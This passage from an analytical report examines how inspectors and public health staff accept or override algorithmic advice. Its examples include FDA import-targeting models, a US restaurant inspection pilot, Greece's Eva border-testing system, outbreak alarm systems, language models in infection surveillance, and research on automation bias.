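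Each model goes through three stages. FDA first trains it on 80 percent of the historical records and tests it on the other 20 percent. Then the model makes predictions for every active foreign supply chain, and FDA sets them aside while field staff sample as usual. Once enough sampling results are in, analysts compare them with the predictions. In the last stage, field staff see the predictions and can use them as advice but still decide what to sample.

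The second stage is a fair test in one respect, because a prediction can't influence staff who haven't seen it. But they sample only what they would have sampled anyway, so this stage can reveal little about the 35 percent of flagged supply chains that FDA found had never been sampled before. The models could help most with these, since inspectors have no earlier results to go on. Van Meer and colleagues don't report how many of these supply chains were in violation.

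The case study gives two figures for the share of supply chains that FDA's software flags. The microbiology model flagged 12 percent of 600,000 active chains, or 72,000. The case study later puts the share at about 17 percent, which would be 102,000 of the same total. The higher figure may cover several models together, but the case study doesn't explain the difference.

### What FDA's results measure

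The models are 70 to 92 percent accurate on past data, and about as accurate or better once staff start using them. Because violations are rare, the share of flagged cases that are actually in violation is a more useful measure than accuracy. In slides FDA presented in 2023, that share was between 5.5 and 18.3 percent, compared with a baseline of 3.0 to 11.4 percent, so more than 80 of every 100 flagged cases were compliant. An inspector who has opened a dozen flagged containers and found nothing wrong could easily conclude that the model doesn't work, even if it is doing as well as FDA expects.

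According to van Meer and colleagues, staff took 184 violative samples in the last quarter of 2024 mainly because a model recommended it. An undated FDA slide deck lists 175 such samples "to date", so the 184 may be a running total rather than a quarterly count. The deck also lists the models' hit rate as two to five times the baseline. If that holds for these samples, staff choosing the same number of shipments in the usual way would have found 37 to 92 of the violations, and the models would account for the other 92 to 147.

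The case study claims that the models spared 9.4 million people from harm. The 184 samples represented 47 million kg of food, or 94 million half-kilogram servings, and FDA assumes that one serving in ten would have made somebody ill. The estimate holds only if all of the food was harmful enough to cause illness at that rate and people would have eaten all of it. It also includes food that inspectors or importers might have stopped without the models.

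The weight itself looks doubtful. FDA gives the food's declared value as $9.1 million, which works out at 19 cents a kilogram. Each sample would also have to stand for about 255,000 kg, or roughly ten full shipping containers. At $2 a kilogram, $9.1 million would buy 4.55 million kg, and the same method would give 910,000 illnesses prevented instead of 9.4 million. For comparison, the largest known US outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic gut infection, sickened 12,883 people in the summer of 2026, according to HealthDay's *Summer's Produce Outbreaks Expose Gaps In FDA Oversight Of Imported Food* (2026). The 184 samples are decent evidence that the models help staff find bad food, but the estimate of illnesses prevented adds almost nothing to that evidence.

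### The missing override rate

None of these figures shows how often FDA's staff reject a model's advice. The 184 samples cover only cases where staff followed the model's recommendation and it turned out to be right, one of four possible outcomes.

Even with counts for all four, an override would be hard to identify. The models flag about 8 percent of shipment lines, which would be 1.2 million lines a year if that rate applied to the 15 million food lines of 2023. Inspectors at a typical port can examine or sample five to seven containers a day. If each flagged line were in a separate container, checking them all would take about 470 ports, each inspecting seven containers a day, every day of the year. Most flagged shipments must therefore go unchecked, whether or not the field staff agree with the model.

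An inspector who leaves a flagged shipment alone may think the model is wrong, may have run out of time, or may have picked another flagged shipment that looked worse. FDA could separate these cases with one extra field on the form. Without it, managers could blame a low rate of following the model on stubborn staff when the cause is a shortage of inspectors.

### The restaurant pilot

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) studies a pilot that avoids part of this problem, because inspectors wrote down their own choices before they saw the software's. A large US city, unnamed in the study, ran the pilot from 1 February to 25 March 2016. Its 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to inspect every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only 40 percent of them, so it mattered which ones they chose.

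The head inspector asked each inspector to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more complex one, from a public contest that over 700 people had signed up for, also used restaurant reviews and other data from Yelp. The city's data team took the top choices from all three rankings, shuffled them and gave each inspector a single list. Inspectors knew that the city had used data to add restaurants to their lists, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

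The city scored violations by severity, giving one point for something like standing water, two for a critical violation that could contaminate food, and five for a direct risk of illness, such as poor refrigeration. The table covers restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. The scores come only from the restaurants that inspectors visited.

| Who ranked it in the top 20? | Restaurants | Inspected | Share inspected | Average points |
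|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm scored about five points higher than those picked only by inspectors, equivalent to one more serious violation per restaurant. Yet inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithm's picks. Nearly all the inspectors favoured their own choices, so the result wasn't due to a few stubborn individuals. Restaurants picked by more than one method, often by both algorithms, had the highest scores, but inspectors visited only 30 percent of them.

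The Yelp data seem to have added little, since the two algorithms did almost equally well. But that comparison depends on only 57 inspections, and the true difference could be about four points in either direction. Two of the researchers had consulted for Yelp, which makes their finding of no clear benefit from its data somewhat more believable.

The lists probably helped inspectors somewhat, although Glaeser and colleagues conclude that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. The 280 inspections in the table averaged 9.2 points, well above the 6.8 points at restaurants that only inspectors had picked. If inspectors had visited the same share of restaurants in every row, the average would have been about 10.3, assuming that the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited. On that assumption, inspectors missed about a tenth of the points they could have found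 because they favoured their own choices. A summary of the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, fits these figures better, because it says the gains did not "fully translate" into improved decisions.

The assumption about skipped restaurants could be wrong. Inspectors might have recognised and skipped the cleaner places among the software's choices, in which case following the lists would have gained less. Glaeser and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing ranks. The software's choices that inspectors visited did not rank noticeably higher on its lists than the inspectors' own choices ranked on theirs, which makes skilful selection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

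### The inspectors' reasons

Finding violations is only part of an inspector's job. Inspectors also have to limit their driving and visit restaurants that nobody has inspected for a long time. They may reasonably prefer finding one serious hazard to finding several broken tiles. If they accepted finding fewer violations to do better on these goals, their overrides could have been right even though they lowered the score.

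Inspectors most often told city staff that they hadn't followed the lists because of distance. Their routes don't support this very well, since they often drove past the nearest of the software's choices to reach a restaurant farther away. The restaurants they had ranked themselves had gone 181 days since the last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' choices, but differences of that size could be due to chance. Inspectors also didn't find more of the serious violations or concentrate on busier restaurants.

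Inspectors may instead have relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, cheaper places and older businesses. The inspectors' choices differed most clearly from the software's in the age of the restaurants. Restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 years for the complex algorithm's choices and 3.2 for the simple one's. A new restaurant may have an untrained kitchen crew, while one that has survived for seven years has already passed many inspections. The other differences were small, so the rules of thumb are a plausible explanation but not an established one.

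The study may make the inspectors look like worse forecasters than they were. It treats their rankings as predictions of violations because the department told them to put risky restaurants first. That is probably close to the truth, but the city asked for the order in which they intended to visit restaurants, so the rankings may also have allowed for traffic or a promise to return somewhere.

The city gave inspectors 1,042 restaurants to inspect in eight weeks. They managed 361, so about two-thirds of the list had to be dropped. Inspectors could see that the data team had added a restaurant but not why, for instance that its last three inspections had all found warm refrigerators. This gave them little reason to change what they already believed. Keeping quiet about the algorithm may have prevented some hostility towards it, but it also gave inspectors no chance to learn that its choices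 were good.

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), the published study, is slightly more favorable to the inspectors than the 2022 draft. In it, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues accept that the inspectors overrode the software partly to serve other department goals, though the overrides still did not improve outcomes.

### What a swap costs

Suppose a model recommends 20 restaurants for inspection, and 30 percent of them have a serious violation. Inspecting all 20 would find six restaurants with serious violations. An inspector replaces them with 20 others, 15 percent of which have a serious violation, and finds three. Nobody sees that she found three fewer, because the city doesn't inspect the restaurants she dropped.

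A shorter route could in principle make up for this. If her choices are close enough together for her to visit 30 restaurants in the same time, she finds 4.5 violations on average, still fewer than six. To find six, she would need to visit 40, and few routes save enough driving to double the number of inspections.

Her swap looks better if she drops only the model's weakest choices. A 30 percent average might come from ten restaurants at 50 percent and ten at 10 percent. If she keeps the first ten and replaces the others with her own at 15 percent, she finds 6.5 violations instead of six. So an inspector can be worse than the model on average and still improve its list if she can tell which recommendations are weak. A list in random order, like the one in the pilot, makes that difficult. A list that showed each restaurant's estimated risk would help her decide when to use her own judgement.

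The severity of violations matters too. Under the city's point system, six minor violations total six points and three serious ones total 15. A department that counted only the number of violations would mark an inspector down for a choice that found three serious violations instead of six minor ones, even though the swap protected diners better.

### Other cities

The researchers also interviewed inspection departments in other large US cities, 29 of them for the 2022 draft and 55 for the published version. The figures here are from the draft. Seven of the 29 departments used data in some way to choose inspections. Those that had tried sophisticated methods had all returned to simpler ones. Every department left the final choice to its inspectors, and more than 70 percent rated that discretion as very important.

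One manager mentioned restaurants near a baseball stadium, which are busier and more likely to neglect hygiene during the season. This is a good reason to override a model that doesn't include the baseball schedule, but the schedule comes out months in advance, so a department could add it. If inspectors keep overriding the model for the same reason, it makes sense to build that reason into the software and leave inspectors to deal with problems that can't be in its data, such as a pipe that burst that morning.

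Two departments gave a different reason for discretion, saying it makes the job more satisfying and reduces burnout. That matters where departments are short of staff, and about three-quarters of the 29 departments were behind on their inspections. If an experienced inspector resigns because software plans her whole day, the city may miss more violations than it did because of her overrides.

In one department with 36 inspectors, 39 percent never used the automated recommendations, and only four inspectors used them every week. Yet in the department's survey, only 6 percent said the tool was not useful. Many inspectors seem to have had no objection to the software but kept planning their days as before. A stricter rule about overrides would have little effect on them, because they never open the list and so have no recommendations to override. Adding the recommendations to the schedule they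 already use might have more effect.

The pilot city kept experimenting with data for a few years, then returned to its old system, which relies on the required number of visits and on public complaints. The study doesn't explain why the city gave up a method that found more violations. The simple algorithm needed only the city's own records, so a lack of data can hardly have been the reason.

### Errors in the inspection records

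An override can also be justified when the records behind a score are misleading. Glaeser and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some inspectors are stricter than others. If a strict inspector covered an area for two years, the restaurants there will have worse records than equally clean ones elsewhere, and a model that compares areas will count the difference as risk.

Fatigue has a similar effect. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, which found that inspectors cite 3.2 percent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. If the decline compounds, the fifth restaurant of the day gets about 12 percent fewer citations than it would have if inspected first. A restaurant that is always inspected last because it is at the edge of town will look cleaner than it is.

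Complaints can also distort the records, depending on how the model counts violations. Take two districts with 100 restaurants each, where 20 percent of restaurants are in violation. Residents of the first complain often and prompt 40 inspections, while residents of the second prompt ten. If complaints are no better than chance at identifying bad kitchens, inspectors record eight violations in the first district and two in the second. A model that counts violations per restaurant will rate the first district as four times as risky, while one that counts them per inspection, as the pilot's simple algorithm did, will correctly rate the two the same.

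An inspector who knows how a score was calculated can correct for some of the flaws in the data. But in the pilot, inspectors who relied on their own impressions did worse than an algorithm trained on imperfect records. Such flaws are therefore a weak reason to ignore a score, unless they affect the restaurant in question.

### Specialists in the UK, Ireland and Singapore

Some food agencies use software further from the inspection, and specialists look at its output before it affects any business. The UK's Food Standards Agency, whose Signals system collects food alerts from around the world, regularly compares its models' output with correct answers to see whether the models are getting worse. It also feeds the cleaned data into a separate, non-AI model that scores the microbial risk of animal products from particular countries. This model runs every six months, and the agency uses the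 scores to help set how often officials check each product at the border. A port official who disagrees with a score could inspect one more consignment, but changing the rate of checks would be up to whoever sets it.

Ireland's system for emerging risks searches scientific papers, news and trade data for early signs of problems that could appear between six months and 20 years ahead. Specialists from several fields validate the output. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland tests new tools separately from its live operations, so that mistakes can't affect anyone, and considers them for use only after expert review. Careful review is easier than at a port because no cargo is waiting, but it is harder to know whether a specialist was right to dismiss a warning when the problem might not appear for 20 years.

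The Singapore Food Agency and Nanyang Technological University have built language-model systems that sort food safety news and extract data on bacteria from scientific papers. Van Meer and colleagues don't mention specialists validating the results in Singapore, and they don't report how often British or Irish specialists reject what the software finds. In all three countries, people can discard a false warning fairly easily, but they never see articles the software filtered out.

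### FDA's newer tools

FDA has continued to expand its use of AI since the case study in the FAO review. National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026) reports that Donald Prater, FDA's deputy commissioner for food, said in July 2026 that the agency was using AI tools to predict which seafood shipments break US law. In November the agency listed import screening among its planned uses of "super intelligence", the term a presidential order requires federal agencies to use for AI. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that FDA says the output will inform its staff's expertise and not replace it, but gives no timetable.

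Meanwhile, the staff whose expertise is supposed to prevail have less time for each decision. In January 2026 FDA reported that merging five regional import review teams into one had cut staff hours by 20 percent, or 3,388 hours a month, which implies that about 13,550 hours a month remained. The agency made admissibility decisions on 75 million lines in 2025, up from 58 million in 2024, counting drugs, devices and other products as well as food. Spread evenly, the remaining hours allow about eight seconds per line. Software clears many lines without review, but even if reviewers looked at only one line in ten, they would have less than a minute and a half for each.

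Visits to foreign producers are also scarce. They fell by 29 percent between 2024 and 2025, to about a twentieth of the goal set by a 2011 law, according to CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026). Prater has pointed to border tests, importers' records and AI as other parts of the agency's oversight. But fewer visits mean fewer new results for the models to learn from, and fewer inspectors who have seen a supplier's packing shed and could give a good reason to doubt the supplier's score.

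A pilot that began in April 2026 might produce the override data that the import models lack. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026), FDA selects facilities for a one-day inspection based on risk, and AI tools help it identify the low-risk ones. Investigators can extend the visit if they find something serious. FDA had completed about 46 of these inspections by late April (FDA, 2026). Most found nothing that required action, and some ran longer than a day.

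An extended visit is in effect an override, because the investigator has decided that the site needs more attention than the agency's selection suggested. FDA plans to measure how often this happens. Like any override rate, the figure will be hard to interpret unless the agency also sends a second team to fully inspect a few randomly chosen sites that passed in one day.

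## What happened when health agencies used automated targeting and alarms

The restaurant inspectors in the American pilot could ignore the software's choices, and usually did. Greek officials had less room to do so in the summer of 2020, when a system called Eva allocated scarce COVID-19 tests among arriving travellers, though officials still made the decisions about whole countries. Outbreak alarms leave people much more to decide, because the software only flags unusual numbers, and epidemiologists dismiss almost all of them.

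### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece tested about 17 percent of arriving households in August and September. Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' age and gender. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how an automated system called Eva sorted travellers into types, in practice by country and sometimes by region. Eva estimated each type's infection rate from about two weeks of test results, then allocated the day's tests at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Tested travellers isolated for a day or two until their results arrived.

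Eva assigned most tests to the types of traveller with the highest estimated infection rates, but reserved some for types with few recent results. Without these reserved tests, it would soon have had no fresh data on travellers who seemed safe, and could have missed a sudden rise in infections among them. Some of the designers' collaborators understandably first saw these tests as wasteful, according to Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. Only about two in 1,000 travellers were infected, and nearly every such test came back negative. The designers persuaded them with charts showing how uncertain each estimate was.

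In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October the ratio fell to 1.36, because fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31 percent of them. Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on the origin country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same peak-season figures for the version published in *Nature*.

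These comparisons were calculated, not measured in a trial. Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from a risky country and 4,000 from a safer one. Eva selects 500 from each group for testing, and the tests find ten infections in the first group and one in the second. Since half of the first group and an eighth of the second were tested, the groups probably had about 20 and eight infections respectively. Testing 1,000 of the 5,000 travellers at random would find a fifth of those 28 infections, or between five and six, compared with 11 using Eva. The method assumes that tested travellers resemble untested ones of the same type, which is plausible because Eva selected on type alone. However, the people who built Eva also evaluated it, and several of them sat on Greece's COVID-19 taskforce.

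### The decisions Greek officials kept

The government set the number of tests for each port. Its expert committee let laboratories pool samples from five people, but refused larger pools and rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy. Within those limits, Eva allocated tests entirely by algorithm.

Officials had more say over "grey-listing", which required travellers from a country to bring a negative test result. Eva proposed candidates, and an estimated infection rate above 0.5 percent typically prompted a discussion. The taskforce helped decide, and the Prime Minister's office reviewed and authorised the decision. Ten countries ended up on the list. In theory the designers could have calculated an ideal cut-off, but the decision-makers wanted the flexibility to consider other factors.

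This division of labour suits the stakes, because a needless test took up a day or two of a traveller's time, while grey-listing a country cut travel from it by about 39 percent. An official reviewing each of the 5,400 daily tests would have known little about the travellers beyond what was on their forms. The drawback of letting officials weigh "other factors" is that, unless they record them, nobody can tell later whether a country stayed off the list because of better evidence or to keep hotel guests coming. Greece was at least well placed to check such decisions, because Eva went on testing travellers from countries that stayed off the list.

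Officials also needed estimates they could follow in order to question a proposal. The designers tried a common machine learning method and added one invented positive test from one country to its data. The estimate for an unrelated country fell by 81 percent, and the estimate for another rose by 504 percent. The first of these two estimates had been above 3 percent, high enough to discuss new travel rules. An official who saw it fall that far overnight would have good reason to distrust the system but no way of knowing which number was right.

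Eva instead used a weighted average:

*estimate = (S × average rate + n × country's own rate) / (S + n)*

*n* is the number of recent tests on travellers from the country, and *S* determines how strongly the average for all types counts. In an invented example, *S* is 300 and the average rate is 0.2 percent. If one of 100 travellers from a country tests positive, the country's own rate is 1 percent but the estimate is only 0.4 percent, too low to start a discussion. If ten of 1,000 test positive, the estimate is about 0.8 percent. An official can see that the same 1 percent rate raises the estimate more when it is based on more tests.

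### From a case count to an alarm

Outbreak alarms compare the current number of cases with the expected number. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City* (Levin-Rector, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) explains the simple version that the city's health department uses. The software compares the past four weeks with 15 similar periods from the previous five years. It raises an alarm if the count is more than two standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread) above the average. If a neighbourhood usually has six *Campylobacter* infections, with a standard deviation of two, an alarm requires at least 11 cases. A reviewer then receives a list of the patients and decides whether to investigate.

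England's system looks for problems earlier, in symptoms that people report to doctors, emergency departments and a telephone helpline. Each day it checks more than 12,000 data series and raises about 100 alarms. An analyst scores each alarm by its size, whether it is a repeat, whether it also appears in other data sources, and whether it goes against the national trend. If the score is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually looks at the season, location, patients' ages and severity. The possible decisions are to alert public health colleagues, keep monitoring, or take no action.

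Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, analysed the records of 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015.

| Decision on record | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 62 | 0.09% |
| Monitor | 380 | 0.56% |
| No action | 150 | 0.22% |
| Blank, counted as no action | 66,913 | 99.12% |

Analysts had scored 97 percent of the alarms, so a blank decision doesn't mean that nobody looked at the alarm. But only about 573 alarms, less than 1 percent, have second-stage scores.

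Most of these dismissals were almost certainly right. Suppose 20 real threats were hidden among the 67,063 alarms that led to no action, and every alert was real. Staff would have been right in 99.97 percent of their dismissals but still have missed 20 of 82 threats, about a quarter.

The earlier rule for holding food, which compares the chance of a violation with *C / L*, also applies to alarms. If an investigation costs $500 and catching a threat early saves $50,000, an alarm is worth investigating when it has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. The average alarm has a much lower chance than that. The 573 that reached the second stage were much more worth investigating, because about one in nine became an alert if nearly all the alerts came from that group. For a disease where a missed outbreak would cost $5 million, the threshold drops to 0.01 percent, and even an average alarm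 would be worth investigating if the agency had the staff.

Analysts also added roughly 70 events that the software had not proposed, about 0.1 percent of all events and about as many as there were alerts. They usually did so because they had noticed a change that triggered no alarm. German data suggest that such initiative can matter. In 2005 and 2006, local health departments detected a larger share of *Campylobacter* and norovirus outbreaks than the algorithms did, and proportionally fewer of their reports were false (Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues, 2008, *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System*).

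Lake and colleagues then trained models to predict the epidemiologists' decisions. The model they recommended recognised 32 of the 62 alerts, marked 22 for monitoring and dismissed eight. It relied a good deal on human judgement, since the most informative item in the data was whether the analyst had called in a consultant. They reasonably conclude that the epidemiologists knew things that were not in the database, and that such a model should support their decisions rather than make them.

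### Too many alarms

Staff can also dismiss alarms because they no longer expect them to be useful. In New York, reviewers complained that the original method produced an unmanageable number of alarms, and they were dismissing them without investigation. The method was partly at fault because it compared recent counts that included unconfirmed cases with past counts from which the department had already removed mistaken cases, which made recent weeks look worse than they were.

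The department corrected the comparison, dropped diseases for which a fast alarm was not useful, and let reviewers set higher minimums for small neighbourhoods. In the first 12 weeks the new method raised 74 alarms; the old one would have raised 134. On one day in June 2013 it raised five instead of 16. One of the five was for 11 *Campylobacter* cases in a single neighbourhood, eight of them in young children from Chinese-speaking families. Investigators linked five of the children to two live-poultry markets, and the department sent the markets advice on hygiene. The old method would have flagged the same cluster, but a reviewer would have had to pick it out from 15 other alarms.

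Levin-Rector and colleagues counted no false alarms from the new method. They had no complete list of real clusters, so they counted an alarm as real if no known flaw in the method explained it. A cluster that arose by chance would also count as real, which weakens their claim.

A system that monitored emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water had a worse record. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes 85 alarms in 17 months, none of them real. The health officials found five a month too many, and the team looked for a further rule to filter the alarms. This was a sensible override of the threshold, but with no real incident on record, the team couldn't check whether the new rule would also suppress a real alarm.

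### Two alarms worth having

New York also runs a daily analysis that looks for disease clusters in space and time. *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 alarms in a year, which staff considered manageable. A looser threshold would have produced about 70.

On Friday, 17 July 2015, the software flagged eight cases of legionellosis, a severe lung infection, in the South Bronx. Staff noticed the increase independently on Monday, and a nurse called about it on Tuesday. The outbreak became the second-largest community outbreak of the disease in the United States, and investigators traced it to a cooling tower. If somebody had dismissed Friday's alarm, the city would probably have lost three days. Dismissing an alarm could have done more harm in November 2014, when the software detected an outbreak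 of *Shigella*, a gut infection, in Brooklyn. The department doesn't routinely investigate single cases of that disease, so it caught the outbreak early only because of the alarm.

The strength of an alarm was a poor guide to whether it needed a response. A cluster as unusual as the one in the South Bronx would appear by chance about once in 500 days of monitoring. A cluster of the parasitic infection giardiasis was rarer, at once in 1,000 days, but all six patients lived in one household and had caught it abroad. The department rightly overrode the alarm and took no action, based on information the software did not have.

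### How analysts filter WHO's news feed

WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system (EIOS) collects news reports, social media posts and official websites instead of case counts. During the pandemic it drew on over 13,000 sources, according to *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Users filter the articles by threat, place, language and source, then flag those worth a closer look.

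WHO's analysts can discard a report, watch it for up to a week or two, or ask national authorities to verify it. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news story about deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a province where cholera is rare. The analyst compares the story with other reports and past trends, consults WHO's cholera experts, and asks the country office to check with the health ministry.

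WHO launched a new version of EIOS, its public health intelligence system, in Berlin on 13 October 2025 with the European Commission and the German health ministry. The new version adds AI, more sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface, according to the EIOS Newsletter. EMPHNET reports in *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* that more than 110 member states and around 30 organisations use the system.

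At Germany's national public health institute, an officer screens articles from 56 sources every weekday morning, using the four questions in the International Health Regulations plus a fifth about media interest in Germany. All the officers on the team then meet to decide what to report. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) found in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* that the team reported 20 threats in two weeks of July 2023, 16 of them through EIOS.

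A wider selection of over 1,000 sources was slightly faster and missed slightly less, but it contained 35,546 articles instead of 1,138. At ten seconds an article, the officer's daily screening would grow from 19 minutes to almost ten hours. The institute's narrow selection therefore looks sound, and an agency can use this kind of comparison to find out what its filter removes.

South Korea's disease control agency screened 99,945 articles between June and October 2023 and identified 425 events. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency detected eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. WHO may have known about some of the eight earlier, since it verifies events before listing them. Both countries evaluated the older version of EIOS, so their results don't show how well the new AI functions filter.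 In Europe, *Epidemic intelligence activities among national public and animal health agencies* suggests that poor filtering and the need for trained staff may have held back the use of such systems.

### Language models in infection surveillance

Recent evaluations of language models come mostly from hospitals, where staff read patients' notes to count infections after surgery. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested one of OpenAI's smaller models at Stanford. The model found every infection and cut manual screening by 66 percent, but it correctly cleared only 69.4 percent of uninfected patients.

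Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an infection. With Stanford's error rates, the model would flag all 20 along with 300 uninfected patients, and staff would reject 300 of its 320 flags. The model would save staff from reading 680 files, but a manager who saw only the 94 percent override rate might conclude it was useless.

A model can correctly flag a case but get its details wrong, which is harder to spot than a false flag. *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities* reports that a model found all 50 infections in a sample of patients with heart implants in the US veterans' health system, but in seven of them it got the timing wrong or linked the infection to the wrong procedure. A reviewer who checked only whether there was an infection would have accepted all seven. An outbreak investigator could face the same problem if a model correctly extracted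 a patient's illness but not the date it began, which helps identify the meal that caused it.

Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, asked the newer GPT-5.1 Thinking to classify 70 invented cases under official definitions. Accuracy started at 78.6 percent and improved with better prompts. The cases contained complete, well-organised information, so real notes could be harder to classify. These evaluations measure how well a model agrees with a careful reviewer or a known answer, but not how often busy staff would correct it in routine work.

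### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even good records of overrides don't show what would have happened if staff had decided differently. If an epidemiologist dismisses an alarm and the outbreak fades after 15 illnesses, probably nobody will connect the cases. If she investigates and her advice stops the outbreak early, the alarm can look false because so few people fell ill. In one Chinese province, health workers took preventive measures after 23 alarms that they never confirmed as outbreaks. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* could not establish whether the measures had prevented anything.

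Two health departments could each receive 1,000 alarms, dismiss 950, and confirm ten outbreaks among the 50 they investigate. They would have identical records, with the same override rate and the same number of confirmed outbreaks, even if one missed a single outbreak and the other missed ten. The first would have caught 91 percent of outbreaks and the second only half.

Records of responses to alarms may also be unreliable. Health units in Ontario took some action on 48 percent of 1,969 alarms about respiratory illness, according to *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*. But staff described a response in 38 percent of the entries where they had noted that none was needed, and described no response in 16 percent of the entries where they had noted that one was needed. The researchers stopped using that part of the data.

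A model trained on past decisions has the same gap. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the English database records what epidemiologists decided, which may not have been correct. If they habitually dismissed a certain kind of real outbreak, the model would learn to dismiss it too, and doing so would raise its measured accuracy.

Eva's designers could reduce this problem by testing some travellers who seemed safe, because each test gave an answer within two days. Random checks work less well for outbreak alarms. If 20 of England's 67,063 dismissals were wrong, staff would have to reinvestigate about 3,350 at random to find one mistake, on average. It would be better to start with the 150 alarms that somebody had marked "no action", since most of these had probably looked serious enough to need a decision. There were only about six of these a month, so staff could compare them with later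 laboratory reports. When staff learn of an outbreak in some other way, they can also search earlier alarms to see whether the software had flagged it and who dismissed the alarm.

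## What experiments show about people checking automated advice

Agency records seldom show whether an official was right to dismiss an alarm, but experiments can test this kind of judgement. Researchers know the right answer, so they can plant errors in the advice and measure how often people catch them. In most experiments people catch too few errors, which is a problem for the many laws and policies that rely on a human check.

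### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one, and that most of the research suggests they can't. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

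People who override automated advice often make things worse. American judges, for example, frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial. According to a 2023 policy brief by the German research institute ZEW, one study found that if judges had followed the recommendations, incarceration would have been considerably lower with no loss of public safety.

Green thinks the difficulty is built into the task. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which he considers harder than making them. He also argues that promising a human check is itself harmful, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors to the official who used it.

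Green would require an agency to explain in writing why the software suits the decision, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before using the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The evidence would come from laboratory experiments the agency runs, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency would keep monitoring those officials afterwards. Until an agency has such evidence, Green would assume that oversight doesn't work.

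How much the software should do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. If the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, Green would let the software decide mostly by itself, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Greece's allocation of COVID-19 tests to travellers fits this fairly well. Officials still decided whether to restrict travel from whole countries, which needed more discretion.

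The burden of proof can reasonably fall on the agency, which has the software and staff to run a test. FDA already hides its import models' predictions from field staff during one stage of testing. It could add a stage in which staff see predictions for old shipments, some deliberately wrong, and decide which shipments to sample.

Green's advice on overrides is less convincing. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using software that needs many overrides. That is right when the model is poor, but even a good model can't account for evidence that appears after it has scored a shipment.

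### Three ways to measure automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms, commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) and omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

The measured effect of wrong advice also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose inspectors misjudge 30 of 100 difficult files when they have no advice, 10 when the advice is right, and 45 when it is wrong. Wrong advice then causes 15 more mistakes than no advice, but 35 more than right advice. An authority deciding whether to use the software at all needs to know how well people do without it.

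Some researchers instead compare software with a human adviser. If people make 45 mistakes whether the wrong advice comes from a computer or a colleague, they show no automation bias on this measure. They still make the mistakes, though, so this result shouldn't reassure an authority very much.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors would catch a language model's errors. The 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

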